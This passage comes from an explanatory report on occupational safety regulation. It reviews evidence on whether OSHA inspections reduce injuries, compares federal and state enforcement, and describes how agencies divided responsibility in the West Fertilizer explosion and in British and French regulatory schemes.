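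The plants Gray and Scholz studied averaged 523 workers, compared with 87 for all manufacturing plants under OSHA. About 26% of them had an inspection in a given year, compared with 2.3% of all plants in OSHA's jurisdiction. Gray and Scholz thought this was a good sample for learning how enforcement works because these firms encountered it, but it is a poor guide to small workshops that have never been inspected.

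### Why no study got the top grade

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Technical Notes for Research Synthesis* grades 27 studies by how confident reviewers were that OSHA's actions had caused the results. The top grade was only for well-run randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets inspected, and none of the studies qualified. Five got the middle grade and the other 22 got the lowest.

Two of the five studies compared plants inspected early in the year with similar plants inspected late in the year. If inspections work quickly, the plants inspected early should have fewer injuries that year. Robert Smith found 16% fewer in 1973 but no reliable difference in 1974, and David McCaffrey found none in 1976 and 1977. This method misses any effect that takes longer than about nine months. It also stopped being valid in 1978, when OSHA responded to a Supreme Court ruling by inspecting the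 more dangerous firms earlier in the year. In two more of the five studies, Gray and Carol Jones counted the violations that inspectors cited on successive visits to the same plants. The number fell most sharply after the first visit, which is evidence about violations rather than injuries.

The remaining study, by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012), was the only one that the reviewers considered both reasonably convincing and highly relevant to OSHA today. California's agency picks some firms in dangerous industries at random for programmed inspections. Levine and his colleagues compared 409 workplaces that had received such an inspection with 409 similar ones that had not. Inspections cut injuries by 9% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Their data were also better than most, because they came from workers' compensation claims rather than employers' survey answers.

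The Labor Department's reviewers did not accept *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* as a randomised trial, because inspectors never reached some of the randomly selected firms. If inspectors tended to skip firms that were winding down, for example, the firms they visited would differ from the comparison group in ways that matching might not fix.

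Many of the studies with the lowest grade, including later work by Gray and Scholz, mixed programmed inspections with ones triggered by a complaint or accident. The grade means the reviewers could not rule out other causes, not that they had shown the results were wrong.

*Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries* (Mischke, Verbeek and colleagues, 2013), a Cochrane systematic review, found two randomised trials of enforcement. In the larger one, a Canadian team randomly chose which of 1,402 workplaces to inspect. Over an average of 21 months, the inspected workplaces had 4% more injuries than the others, with a margin of error from 10% fewer to 21% more. A small Swedish trial, which measured physical strain on workers instead of injuries, also found no clear effect.

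The Canadian and Californian results conflict less than they seem to. When Mischke and colleagues split the Californian results by time, injuries at the inspected firms were 2% lower in the short term, 13% lower after about two years and 23% lower after about four. Only the last figure was clearly more than chance, and the Canadian team had stopped counting long before that point. The slow improvement does not quite fit Gray and Scholz's explanation, because the benefit should fade if inspections merely drew managers' attention for a while. Growing benefits seem more likely to come from new equipment or routines. Much of this depends on one study of 818 firms in one state, and Mischke and colleagues rated the evidence as a whole low to very low in quality.

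Inspections may also have become less effective over time. In a 2005 study of American manufacturing, Gray and Mendeloff found that inspections with penalties reduced injuries that led to lost working days by about 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91 and 1% in 1992–98. The last figure was indistinguishable from zero. The Labor Department's reviewers gave this study their lowest grade for causal evidence, and Mischke and colleagues could not tell whether the decline was real. Plant size may explain part of it. In an earlier paper on 1992–98, Gray and Mendeloff had found no effect at plants with more than 250 workers but some effect at smaller ones, especially non-union plants with fewer than 100. Large plants are over-represented in the federal injury survey they used. Levine and his colleagues studied mostly small firms in an overlapping period and found an effect.

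### Which injuries fall

*Inside the Black Box* (Mendeloff and Gray, 2005) compared three ways inspections might prevent injuries. Suppose an inspector fines the packaging plant for its missing guard. The plant might just replace the guard, in which case only injuries from machinery should fall. It might check whether it is breaking any other OSHA standards, which should also reduce eye injuries and falls from ladders. Or its managers might start taking safety more seriously in general, which should reduce even back strains, although OSHA has no standard on lifting.

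A study of 16,036 manufacturing plants between 1992 and 1998 looked at how injuries changed in plants that had received an inspection with a penalty in the previous four years. At plants with fewer than 250 workers, the largest effect was on injuries from exertion, such as lifting, pulling and repetitive movements, which OSHA standards do not address. The estimated effects were close to zero for injuries from flying objects or from getting caught in machinery, which the standards do address. However, citing a plant for breaking the general rule on protective equipment did reduce the kinds of injury that such equipment prevents.

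Mendeloff and Gray concluded that penalties often make managers pay more attention to safety overall. If they are right, the specific violation cited may matter less than having an inspector visit and take the plant's safety seriously. An inspector who spends the visit discussing how the work is organised might achieve the same result without a fine, but Mendeloff and Gray studied only inspections that ended in a penalty, so their data cannot confirm this.

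A drop in recorded injuries after a fine could also reflect underreporting. Strained backs are among the easiest injuries to leave off the record, and a recent fine gives managers a new reason to omit them.

### Do firms stay in compliance?

Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections*, took 23,499 inspections of manufacturing plants between 1992 and 2002 that had found serious violations and checked whether inspectors cited the same plant for the same thing over the following ten years. Lapses look rare in official figures. Only 1.5% of violations cited in manufacturing between 1992 and 2012 were classed as repeats, and inspectors recorded a complete failure to fix the problem in about one case in 250.

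Inspectors could class a violation as a repeat only if it recurred within three years or, from 2008, within five years. To find a repeat, they also have to return, look at the right part of the plant and have the right training. OSHA's safety specialists rarely cite health standards, so counting their visits as checks on dust or noise makes compliance look better than it is. When Mendeloff and colleagues looked only at health inspections for health standards, and safety inspections for safety standards, they found considerably higher rates of repeated violation for some standards.

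They also found that plants were more often caught again violating standards that carried higher initial penalties or that experts considered more hazardous. Mendeloff and colleagues suspect this is because inspectors look harder for violations they consider important, not because larger fines worsen compliance. Since citations depend partly on how hard inspectors look, the drop in citations after a first visit that Gray and Jones had found does not clearly show that plants became safer.

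In an earlier study, Mendeloff asked a panel of inspectors how likely they would have been to detect various violations on a visit the day before an accident. They put the chance above 80% for machine guarding violations and between 20% and 50% for most others. In the worked example about hidden violations, a firm with a discount factor of 0.8 cooperated only if it expected the agency to catch at least a quarter of evasions. If an inspector came every year, the chance of detection would be that high for many violations. But if only 2.3% of plants are visited in a year, as in 1980, the chance of being caught even for a missing guard is about 2%, unless somebody complains. Fear of detection can therefore hardly explain why most small plants comply.

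Mischke and colleagues describe a Canadian study in which workers and supervisors followed every safety rule while the inspector was there, then went back to their usual practices. Construction workers and loggers interviewed in other countries mostly supported enforcement but doubted that it did much good, because they rarely saw an inspector.

### Warnings, publicity and jobs

An agency with few inspectors can try to influence firms it does not visit. In a 2004 study, the consultancy ERG looked at manufacturers that OSHA had notified by letter of a possible inspection. Their injuries fell after the letter, and fell further if an inspection followed. This suggests that the letters and inspections helped, but OSHA targets firms with poor records, and some of those would have improved anyway.

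*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) provides a better test of general deterrence. From 2009, OSHA issued a press release when a firm's penalties exceeded a threshold, usually $40,000. Firms just above and just below the threshold are probably much alike, but only those above it were named in the local news. Johnson therefore compared workplaces near firms on either side of the threshold. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry had far fewer violations and fewer injuries. He estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

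That is a very large effect for a cheap measure. It also complicates the choice between punishing and persuading, because the public notice influenced firms that had had no contact with an inspector. A cooperative agency that settles everything privately gives up this deterrent effect, although greater candour from firms may make up for it.

Levine and his colleagues found no change in sales, payroll, employment, creditworthiness or the survival of firms after an inspection, although employers often argue that enforcement reduces employment. The Canadian trial found no difference in the number of firms that went out of business. Both results concern typical inspections. A very large fine might still close a weak firm, and studies of a few hundred workplaces would probably not detect it.

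### Injuries that nobody reports

Many of these studies rely on injury counts reported by employers. An employer can leave a sprained wrist off the injury log but can hardly conceal a death. Mischke and colleagues considered deaths the only outcome free of this problem, but none of the studies they reviewed measured deaths separately.

The bias can go either way. A firm that has had an inspection may hide injuries to avoid another, which makes the inspection look more effective than it was. Or an inspector may find gaps in the injury log and the firm may start recording properly, so injuries appear to rise after the visit. In the early 1980s, OSHA's policy gave plants a reason to hide injuries, because inspectors checked the log first and ended the inspection if the plant's injury rate was below the manufacturing average. Gray and Scholz's data come from these years.

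Workers respond to incentives too. Under American workers' compensation, an injured employee usually has to wait a few days before receiving any money, and the wait varies by state. *Has Devolution Injured American Workers?*, Morantz's study of building firms, found that each extra day of waiting was associated with about 6% fewer reported injuries and about 4% more deaths. A longer wait is unlikely to have made building sites both safer and deadlier, so workers probably did not report minor injuries when they had little to gain. Morantz suggests that workers who put off treatment may also have been at greater risk of a fatal accident later.

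The workers' compensation claims that Levine and his colleagues used are also an imperfect record of injuries. But inspectors do not normally judge a firm by its claims, so the firm has less reason to suppress them after an inspection.

### Does the inspector's manner matter?

The simplest test of persuasion is to compare enforcement with pure advice. American states offer employers free consultation visits, in which an official points out hazards but cannot issue fines. Two studies in Washington State, covering 1997 to 2009, compared these visits with ordinary inspections. Both found that workers' compensation claims fell after inspections. After consultations, one found a fall that could have been due to chance, and the other found mixed results.

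This counts somewhat against advice, but the comparison may be distorted because firms have to request a consultation. Those that do may already be working on safety, or may be in trouble and looking for help. The studies also tested advice with no threat of enforcement behind it, which Ayres and Braithwaite never recommended.

Mendeloff and Gray regard it as established that the effect of OSHA inspections on injuries is concentrated in those that impose penalties. This is not necessarily evidence that a coercive style works better, because an inspector who imposes no penalty has usually found nothing serious, and a plant with nothing seriously wrong has little room to improve. A fair test of style would compare inspectors who find the same problem, such as a missing guard, and deal with it differently.

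Penalties also seem to have a limited and uneven effect. Mischke and colleagues report a study in which inspections with penalties cut injuries by 7% in the short term but not later. David Weil found that higher penalties improved compliance among small woodworking firms but not among large construction firms. OSHA's usual fines may be too small for large firms to notice.

Only a few researchers have studied enforcement style directly. In 1991 Scholz tested his theory of cooperation by comparing OSHA enforcement across states, and reported that enforcement reduced injuries more where it was more cooperative. This is the most direct support for his theory in workplace safety. But states with cooperative agencies may differ in their industries, unions and politics, any of which could affect injuries.

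Peter May and Robert Wood (2003) studied building inspectors and homebuilders in Washington State. They found little direct connection between an inspector's style and how well builders complied with the building code. Style seemed to matter mainly by affecting builders' willingness to cooperate and their knowledge of the rules. These findings may not apply to workplace injuries, because the study looked at code compliance and builders see inspectors far more often than most employers do.

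Mischke and colleagues found one study, by Igor Burstyn and others in Canada, that classified safety inspectors by attitude. Autonomy-oriented inspectors try to get managers to accept the reasons for a rule and choose how to comply, while coercive-oriented ones rely on pressure. The study found no difference between the two groups. Mischke and colleagues say at one point that it compared injury rates, but elsewhere they list the outcome as the number of visits an inspector needed before a firm fixed the problems. By that measure, persuasion was no slower than pressure. But the number of visits doesn't measure how many workers got hurt, and a firm can satisfy an inspector without becoming much safer. Style may well matter less than either side in the dispute assumed, but one study with such an indirect outcome is weak evidence for that.

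### Federal and state inspectors

State plans cover private firms in 21 states under nearly the same rules as federal OSHA's, so differences in injuries might show the effect of different enforcement. Morantz compared the two systems in construction, using records from the late 1980s and the 1990s.

| Construction firms | Federal enforcement | State enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections per large firm per year | 3.0 | 6.5 |
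| Serious violations cited per inspection | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| Fine collected per worker per inspection (1987 dollars) | $71 | $20 |
| Reported injuries causing lost or restricted work, per 100,000 hours | 2.74 | 3.28 |
| Deaths per 100,000 workers | 17.9 | 15.1 |

State inspectors came more often than federal inspectors but were milder. Morantz compared inspections that had found similar violations, to check whether state fines were lower only because building firms in those states were safer. State inspectors were still 15 to 18 percentage points less likely to collect a fine, and the fines they did collect were about a quarter to a third smaller. Both systems made about the same use of free consultation visits, so firms under state inspection were punished less but did not get more advice.

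After adjusting for the size and type of firm and for differences between states, Morantz found that injuries causing lost or restricted work were about 7% to 15% more common under state enforcement, but deaths were about 11% to 18% less common. The difference in deaths was statistically reliable in every version of the analysis that excluded vehicle accidents, which safety inspectors can do little about. An earlier study by John Charles Bradbury also found fewer workplace deaths in states with their own programmes.

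One of Morantz's two explanations is that firms facing federal inspectors may report fewer injuries because they fear stricter treatment. To account for the whole gap, these firms would have to leave out roughly 6% to 13% of the injuries that similar firms in the other states report. That isn't implausible, given how many injuries go unrecorded. But underreporting would explain only the apparent advantage of federal enforcement, not why more workers died under it.

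The other possibility is that each style suits a different kind of accident. Falls cause more than a third of deaths in construction but only 22% of nonfatal injuries, so what prevents deaths may not prevent other injuries. Morantz draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that flexible organisations cope better with unexpected disasters and rule-bound ones with routine hazards. Frequent visits from mild inspectors might then catch unusual, deadly situations, while strict citation might reduce everyday injuries. This is a guess, and Morantz also found that state inspectors visited large firms about twice as often, so the number of visits alone might explain the lower death rate.

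The measurements also come from different groups of firms. Morantz's data on inspections cover only the largest fifth of construction firms by revenue, but the difference in nonfatal injuries came from small and medium-sized firms. Among workplaces with at least 40 employees, the two systems had about the same injury rates.

Morantz also asked whether repeated visits made firms comply better. Inspectors found fewer serious violations on each successive visit to a site or firm under federal enforcement, but not under state enforcement. The difference came from firms with a long series of inspections, which were much more common in the state system. Over the first several visits, the two systems did equally well. Inspectors may keep returning only to firms that refuse to improve, which would make persistent agencies look ineffective.

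Each state chose whether to run its own programme, so Morantz writes that the arrangement "is not a natural experiment". State officials she interviewed did not think that high injury rates had influenced the choice, and reliable figures by state did not exist when most states made it. But many of the states that chose to run their own programmes had been early leaders in workplace safety, so they may have had lower death rates for reasons that predate OSHA.

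Jung and Makowsky (2013), in *The Determinants of Federal and State Enforcement of Workplace Safety Regulations*, compared state and federal enforcement over a much larger set of 1.6 million inspections in all industries from 1990 to 2010. State and federal inspectors were about equally likely to find a violation and to impose a fine instead of a warning, but state inspectors set smaller initial fines. State inspectors were also less likely to find a violation when local unemployment was high, but federal inspectors were not.

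Both groups changed their behaviour depending on which party held the White House. Under Republican presidents, federal inspectors were 6 percentage points more likely to find a violation but 7 points less likely to impose a fine for one. This fits May and Winter's distinction between formality and coercion, because the same inspectors became more formal but less coercive.

Jung and Makowsky did not measure injuries, so they could not say which system worked better. But their findings point to a mistake that anyone comparing the systems could make. Injuries tend to fall in a recession, partly because firms hire fewer inexperienced workers. If state inspectors also become more lenient in a recession, a researcher who overlooks the economy will attribute the drop in injuries to leniency.

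### Why chance almost never decides style

The same problem arises within an agency, because inspectors treat different kinds of firms differently. If an inspector is patient with well-run companies and harsh with negligent ones, patience will be associated with low injury rates even if it prevents no injuries. Researchers can adjust for a firm's size and industry, but they rarely know whether its managers are conscientious, which is what the inspector was responding to.

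Agencies also assign inspectors by district and specialism, so one inspector may handle all the foundries in a region and another all the dentists. Comparing their records partly means comparing foundries with dentists. Style is also hard to observe, because an agency's database records citations, fines and hours but not whether the inspector explained the hazard or shouted at the foreman, so researchers use fines as a proxy.

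Mischke and colleagues argue that randomised trials should not be very difficult, since agencies already choose many firms at random. An agency could also randomly assign each firm one of two inspectors known for different styles. The trial would need to be large, because the Canadian team, with 1,402 workplaces, could not distinguish a 10% fall in injuries from no change. The difference between two kinds of visit is probably smaller than the difference between a visit and none, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many workplaces.

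If improvements take as long as the Californian results suggest, the firms would also need to stay in the trial for four years or more. In the United States, the 1970 Act makes citations mandatory, so federal OSHA could vary how its inspectors talk to managers more easily than it could test leaving violations uncited.

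## How have agencies divided responsibility for one workplace?

Most studies of enforcement follow one agency and the firms it inspects, but many workplaces answer to several agencies. An oil barge, for example, is both a workplace and a vessel, and a fertilizer warehouse may concern the officials who handle worker safety, pollution control, counterterrorism and fire prevention. Legislators have divided responsibility for such sites in very different ways, and accident investigators have documented in detail how some of these arrangements failed.

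### When OSHA gives way

Under section 4(b)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, OSHA has no power over working conditions for which other federal agencies "exercise statutory authority" to set or enforce safety rules. Congress wanted to spare employers overlapping regulation, but it did not specify how much another agency must do before OSHA loses its authority. That question reached the Supreme Court after an explosion on a drilling barge.

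In April 1997 Mallard Bay Drilling had a barge, Rig 52, towed into Louisiana's waters, where the crew drilled a well more than two miles deep. In June, gas leaked from the well and spread through the barge, and a spark in the pump room probably ignited it. The explosion killed four of the crew and injured two. The Coast Guard investigated only what it called "purely vessel issues", because it did not regulate drilling in state waters and lacked the expertise to analyse the failure of a well. The Coast Guard had never inspected Rig 52, and the law did not require it to.

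OSHA used the Coast Guard's findings to cite Mallard Bay for not evacuating the crew promptly, having no proper emergency plan and not training its workers for emergencies. The penalty was $4,410 for each citation. The company did not deny the charges but argued that only the Coast Guard could regulate safety on a vessel, and a federal appeals court agreed. Under that ruling, OSHA could not have enforced safety law even on a barge that the Coast Guard did not inspect. The Coast Guard did not want this exclusive power, and its chief counsel is listed among the lawyers on the Justice Department's *Brief for the Petitioner*, which argued OSHA's side.

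In *Chao v. Mallard Bay Drilling, Inc.* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court without dissent. It held that OSHA keeps its jurisdiction when another agency has the power to regulate but does not use it, and that an agency that regulates some hazards displaces OSHA only for those hazards. The Coast Guard's rules for uninspected vessels covered items such as life preservers and fire extinguishers, but not the dangers of drilling from a barge in inland waters.

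An agency can still displace OSHA without writing a rule for every hazard, by taking charge of a whole category of workplaces. The Coast Guard has done this for the 14 types of vessel it inspects. In a 1983 memorandum, OSHA agreed not to enforce its law on the working conditions of seamen aboard these vessels, even where the Coast Guard has no specific rule. If a seaman on an inspected tanker faces a hazard covered by an OSHA standard but not by a Coast Guard rule, OSHA cannot cite his employer for it. The Coast Guard's rules can also displace OSHA's when they are less strict.

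The justices also left open what a "working condition" is. The Labor Department thinks it means a particular hazard. Some courts have taken it to mean the area where an employee normally works. Suppose another agency has a rule about fire extinguishers in a pump room, and the pump has an unguarded belt. OSHA can cite the employer for the belt if a working condition is a hazard, but if it is an area, OSHA may have to leave the whole room to the other agency, even if that agency has never addressed belts.

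### Seven public bodies and one fertilizer warehouse

Congress divided responsibility for chemical accidents differently. In 1990 it told both OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules to prevent them, and specified that the EPA's work would not displace OSHA's under section 4(b)(1). OSHA would protect workers, while the EPA would protect people living nearby. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) later got its own programme to keep dangerous chemicals from terrorists.

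All three had power over the West Fertilizer Company, which sold fertilizer to farmers in the small town of West, Texas. On the evening of April 17, 2013, the company's wooden warehouse caught fire with 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate inside. This common fertilizer can detonate when hot and contaminated. About 20 minutes after the first reports of fire, some 30 tons of it exploded, killing 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injuring more than 260 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016) sets out what each public body could have done about the site. The Board investigates chemical accidents but cannot regulate or fine.

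| Public body | Power over the site | What it knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA | A rule on storing more than 1,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate | Last inspected in 1985, and cited the plant over ammonia, respirators and records |
| EPA | Required accident prevention plans for listed chemicals | Had a plan for the plant's ammonia; ammonium nitrate was not on its list |
| DHS | Security screening, from 2,000 pounds in packages | Did not know about the ammonium nitrate, because the company never filed the form |
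| Texas environmental commission | Air permits | Cited the company in 2006 over ammonia |
| State health department | Received yearly chemical inventories | The 2012 inventory listed the ammonium nitrate |
| County planning committee | Wrote the emergency plan | Received the inventories but left the plant out of its plan |
| Volunteer fire department | Could ask to inspect the plant | Received the inventories but held no drills there |

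The company also kept anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas stored as a liquid under pressure, in tanks beside the warehouse. Regulators focused mostly on the ammonia. The EPA's rule required the company to review how it might escape. The company's 2011 plan listed equipment failure and earthquakes among the hazards but not fire or explosion. The Chemical Safety Board found that employees and firefighters understood the ammonia better than the ammonium nitrate. Some employees did not know that the ammonium nitrate could explode.

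OSHA did have a rule on ammonium nitrate, but it was in the middle of a standard called "Explosives and Blasting Agents". In 1997 the fertilizer industry's main trade association told the EPA that the rule did not apply to firms that handled no explosives. That was wrong, but OSHA had done little to correct it. OSHA cited firms under the rule after only 19 inspections between 1974 and 1999, and then not at all until the explosion. The last fertilizer business among them was in Florida in 1997, where, according to PBS, an employee had complained.

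Better enforcement would not have solved the whole problem, because the rule permitted wooden bins if the owner treated them to keep the fertilizer from soaking in. The Chemical Safety Board pointed out that treated wood still burns. The rule also required sprinklers only for more than 2,500 tons of bagged ammonium nitrate.

OSHA has a stricter standard, process safety management, which requires firms to analyse what could go wrong with the most dangerous chemicals, which OSHA lists. Ammonium nitrate met the criteria for the list but was not on it. OSHA considered adding it in the late 1990s but gave up because of "resource constraints and other priorities". Ammonia, a toxic gas, was on the list, and the company's warehouse held 17 tons of it in liquid form, more than three times the threshold amount. But OSHA exempted retailers, which it interpreted as businesses that earned more than half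 their income from direct sales to end users. Farmers count as end users, so the company was exempt.

County and state officials made a similar mistake about a different exemption. Federal law requires firms to send an inventory of their hazardous chemicals each year to the state, the local planning committee and the fire department. Fertilizer that a retailer holds for sale to farmers is exempt from this inventory. But the exemption does not cover emergency planning for very toxic chemicals such as ammonia, and the EPA did not extend it to dealers that, like this one, blended their own fertilizer. Both the county and the state concluded that the whole site was exempt. The Chemical Safety Board partly blamed the EPA, which had published answers to hypothetical cases but little general guidance.

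The company had reported the ammonium nitrate to the state, the county and the firefighters, but the federal department that was supposed to know about it did not. According to PBS, federal agencies stressed after the accident that states do not have to share such data with them. The National Law Review, summarising an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted that OSHA lacked the information to target ammonium nitrate sites for inspection.

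It is harder to say whether a visit from OSHA or DHS would have changed anything. The Chemical Safety Board thought it could have, because the owners had complied once somebody told them what the law required. The company hired help to write an accident plan after the EPA cited it, and began maintenance and inspection programmes after the Texas environmental commission did. But an insurer had repeatedly told the owners to fix hazards such as corroded wiring, and dropped them in 2010 because they had not. They seem to have taken regulators more seriously than insurers, which supports the Board's view. By 2013 the insurer had known for years that the plant neglected fire risks, but had no obvious agency to tell.

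Texas had no state fire code (Center for Public Integrity, 2014), and West had no zoning rules when the plant opened in the early 1960s, surrounded by fields. The town later built a nursing home, an apartment block and several schools nearby. The explosion wrecked an intermediate school 552 feet away just before eight in the evening, after the children had gone home.

Agencies also hindered one another after the explosion. The federal firearms and explosives bureau and the state fire marshal held the site as a crime scene for about four weeks, which delayed the Chemical Safety Board's evidence gathering and witness interviews. The cause was still undecided in January 2016, when faulty wiring, an electric golf cart and arson were all considered possible. That May, the bureau announced that somebody had set the fire deliberately.

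### What coordination could and couldn't fix

President Obama responded in August 2013 with Executive Order 13650, which put the heads of DHS, the EPA and the Labor Department jointly in charge of a working group. According to OSHA's *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security* (2014), the order also directed federal agencies to share information, coordinate with state and local partners, modernise their rules and identify best practices. It did not make any one agency responsible for a site. Each agency kept its own list of chemicals, thresholds and exemptions, because these came from its own statutes and regulations.

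The group's easiest job was to publish advice, and within the month it issued a joint advisory on storing ammonium nitrate. Counting the warehouses was harder. GAO's *Chemical Safety* found that neither OSHA nor the EPA required firms to report their holdings to them. At least 1,300 sites in 47 states had reported to DHS by August 2013, but nobody knew the total. After comparing DHS's figures for Texas with those of two state agencies, GAO (2014) urged the federal agencies to find ways to share data with each other and with the states.

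Changing the rules was harder still. In 2015 OSHA narrowed the retail exemption, a change that by the industry's count would have brought more than 3,800 businesses under process safety management for their ammonia. OSHA made the change in a memorandum, without the public notice and comment that a new standard requires, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2016. When the Chemical Safety Board published its report in January 2016, ammonium nitrate was still missing from both the OSHA and EPA lists. The Board had asked both agencies to cover reactive chemicals in 2002, eleven years before the explosion. The Texas Tribune (2016) reported that the Board found the legislation Texas had passed since the explosion "not entirely adequate".

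In July 2023, Congress let the legal authority for the DHS programme lapse. DHS had been the only federal agency to which these sites had to report their ammonium nitrate, and it could no longer require those reports.

The executive order could help agencies that had power but lacked information. It could do little about a chemical that two of them had left off their lists, because each would have to issue its own new rule to add it.

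### Britain's joint authority

Britain regulates major accident hazards by site. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, first made in 1999 to carry out a European directive and revised in 2015, apply to places that hold large quantities of dangerous substances. The regulator, called the competent authority, has no staff of its own. In England it consists of the HSE and the Environment Agency acting jointly, and in Scotland and Wales the HSE acts with each nation's environmental regulator.

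The operator notifies this authority once, for both agencies. Operators of upper-tier sites, which hold the largest quantities, must also submit a safety report showing that they have identified their major hazards and taken the necessary measures against them. Officials from both agencies examine the report. HSE inspectors concentrate on harm to people and the environmental inspectors on harm to land and water, and they plan their inspections together. If the measures are seriously deficient, the authority must prohibit the operation. The local council writes an emergency plan for the surrounding area, using information the operator must supply.

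Under this arrangement, the operator cannot tell the environmental regulator about a tank but not the safety regulator, as the company in West did with its state and federal regulators. Both British agencies have to reach a conclusion on the safety report, so neither can skip it on the assumption that the other has read it.

But the regime would not have covered West. It applies to ordinary fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate only at 1,250 tonnes or more, and the Texas company had no more than 160 tons, including a loaded railcar. Its 17 tons of ammonia were also well below the 50-tonne threshold. A joint authority prevents confusion among its members about the sites on its list, but smaller sites rely on ordinary inspection.

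Britain regulates the location of dangerous sites separately. Anyone who wants to store more than a set quantity of a hazardous substance needs consent from a local body, usually the planning authority. According to the Chemical Safety Board, that body must consult the HSE and the Environment Agency, but it weighs their advice against other interests and makes the decision itself. The local body therefore gets the national agencies' advice before anybody builds.

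In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot north of London, which was under the joint regime. The gauge had stuck, and the separate switch that should have stopped the flow failed. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, and fuel and firefighting foam polluted the groundwater. The two agencies jointly prosecuted five companies, and in 2010 a court ordered the companies to pay about £9.5 million in fines and costs.

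The accident harmed people, buildings and groundwater, so it fell within both agencies' duties, and there was little doubt about who should investigate or prosecute. Those clear responsibilities had not kept the tank from overflowing. Combining two regulators does not give either of them more time on site, and an inspector finds a defect like a faulty switch only by asking for the test records or seeing a test.

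### One inspector for the whole labour code

France and Spain went further, and each made one inspectorate responsible for nearly all of employment law. The economist Michael Piore and the sociologist Andrew Schrank compare this system with the American one in *Root-Cause Regulation* (2018). A French labour inspector deals with safety, working hours, pay, employment contracts and the rights of workers' representatives. In the United States, OSHA handles safety, the Wage and Hour Division handles minimum wages and overtime, the National Labor Relations Board handles union rights, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission handles discrimination. An American employer may deal with officials from all four agencies, each with a different form and no authority over the others' subjects.

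Suppose the packaging plant with the missing guard has been running its crew for seventy hours a week. Tired workers jam the machine more often, which gives them more reason to leave the guard off. An OSHA inspector cites the plant for the missing guard. A wage investigator, if one comes, checks whether the crew got overtime pay. A French inspector who sees the time sheets and the rollers on the same visit can work out that the long hours cause both problems and make the manager address the hours.

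Piore and Schrank think the main advantage of a generalist is seeing all of a firm's violations. Different violations often have one cause in the way the firm does business, and a generalist can look for it. She can also weigh the total cost of compliance, tell the manager to fix the most dangerous problem this week, and let the rest wait until the firm can afford it. Specialists cannot bargain this way because each covers only one subject.

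The model depends on inspectors' discretion. The International Labour Organization's 1947 convention on labour inspection, which France and Spain have ratified and the United States has not, lets inspectors choose whether to warn and advise or to start proceedings. OSHA does not have that choice, so merging the American agencies would not by itself create French-style inspectors. The laws they enforce also account for some of the difference. France limits the working week, while American law generally requires only extra pay for adults who work long hours, so in the example no American agency could order the crew to go home.

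Critics can reasonably object that no inspector knows enough about payroll fraud, solvents and scaffolding to be good at all three. Discretion over so many subjects also gives a corrupt or lazy inspector more chances to overlook violations. Piore and Schrank respond to the worry about discretion by arguing that inspectors who regularly discuss their cases with colleagues and supervisors can develop common standards without a rulebook. Their argument relies mostly on history and on interviews and observation in several countries, including Latin American ones that adopted the model. They make a good case that generalists solve problems that specialists miss, but they do not show that fewer workers get hurt when generalists do the inspections.

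Even in France, the generalist inspector enforces only labour law, while inspectors working under environmental law oversee dangerous industrial installations. In September 2001, ammonium nitrate exploded at a Toulouse chemical plant that was subject to both inspectorates, killing 31 people, some of them outside the gates.

### One council's advice, binding on the rest

In Britain, the HSE inspects factories, farms and building sites, but local councils enforce safety law in most shops, offices and warehouses. A supermarket chain with stores in 150 districts therefore deals with 150 councils that all do the same job. The businessman Philip Hampton, whose 2005 Treasury review led to fewer inspections, also wanted to address this fragmentation by merging 31 national regulators into seven and having councils apply the law more consistently.

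Parliament created the Primary Authority scheme in the Regulatory Enforcement and Sanctions Act 2008, and the scheme began the following year. A company partners with one council, which becomes its primary authority and advises it on how to comply. The company usually pays for the council's time. Other councils still inspect the company's stores, but they must normally notify the primary authority before taking enforcement action. The primary authority can forbid the action if it contradicts advice the company has received and followed. A council that disagrees can appeal to central government.

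Suppose the chain uses machines to crush cardboard boxes, and its primary authority has approved the procedure for clearing jams. An inspector two hundred miles away visits a store where the machine stands in a cramped passage and thinks the procedure is dangerous there. She has to tell the primary authority that she intends to serve a notice, then wait up to five working days to hear whether she may. If she believes somebody is at immediate risk of serious harm, she can act first and notify the authority afterwards.

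The company gets one reliable answer, so it is worth paying for a single good procedure. Councils avoid working out the same question 150 times. The primary authority hears what inspectors find all over the country, so it may notice that the same machine has trapped hands in Leeds and Exeter. In West, by contrast, no official had the job of putting together what the others knew.

The arrangement then depends on the quality of one council's advice. In 2015 the appliance maker Whirlpool disclosed that fluff could catch fire in millions of tumble dryers it had sold in Britain. Its primary authority was the trading standards service in Peterborough, a city of about 200,000 people. Peterborough accepted that owners could keep using the dryers while waiting for a repair, as long as they did not leave them unattended. In August 2016 a dryer awaiting repair started a fire in a London tower block.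 The consumer group Which? went to court over Peterborough's handling of the case. Early in 2017 the council served notices on Whirlpool, which then told owners to unplug the machines.

This dispute was about product safety, but councils enforce workplace law in shops under the same scheme. Steve Tombs, the critic of Britain's declining inspections, has also attacked the payments, since a council that relies on a company's fees has a reason not to annoy it. The scheme also lets that council stop others from acting. Safeguards include the emergency exception and the appeal, but an inspector with dozens of other shops to visit may decide that a borderline case is not worth the correspondence.

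### Conflicting duties inside one agency

The US Minerals Management Service, which the Interior Department set up in 1982, had no rival agency to coordinate with for most of its work, and it failed in a different way. It leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year in royalties, and regulated drilling safety. The Coast Guard was responsible for the vessels.

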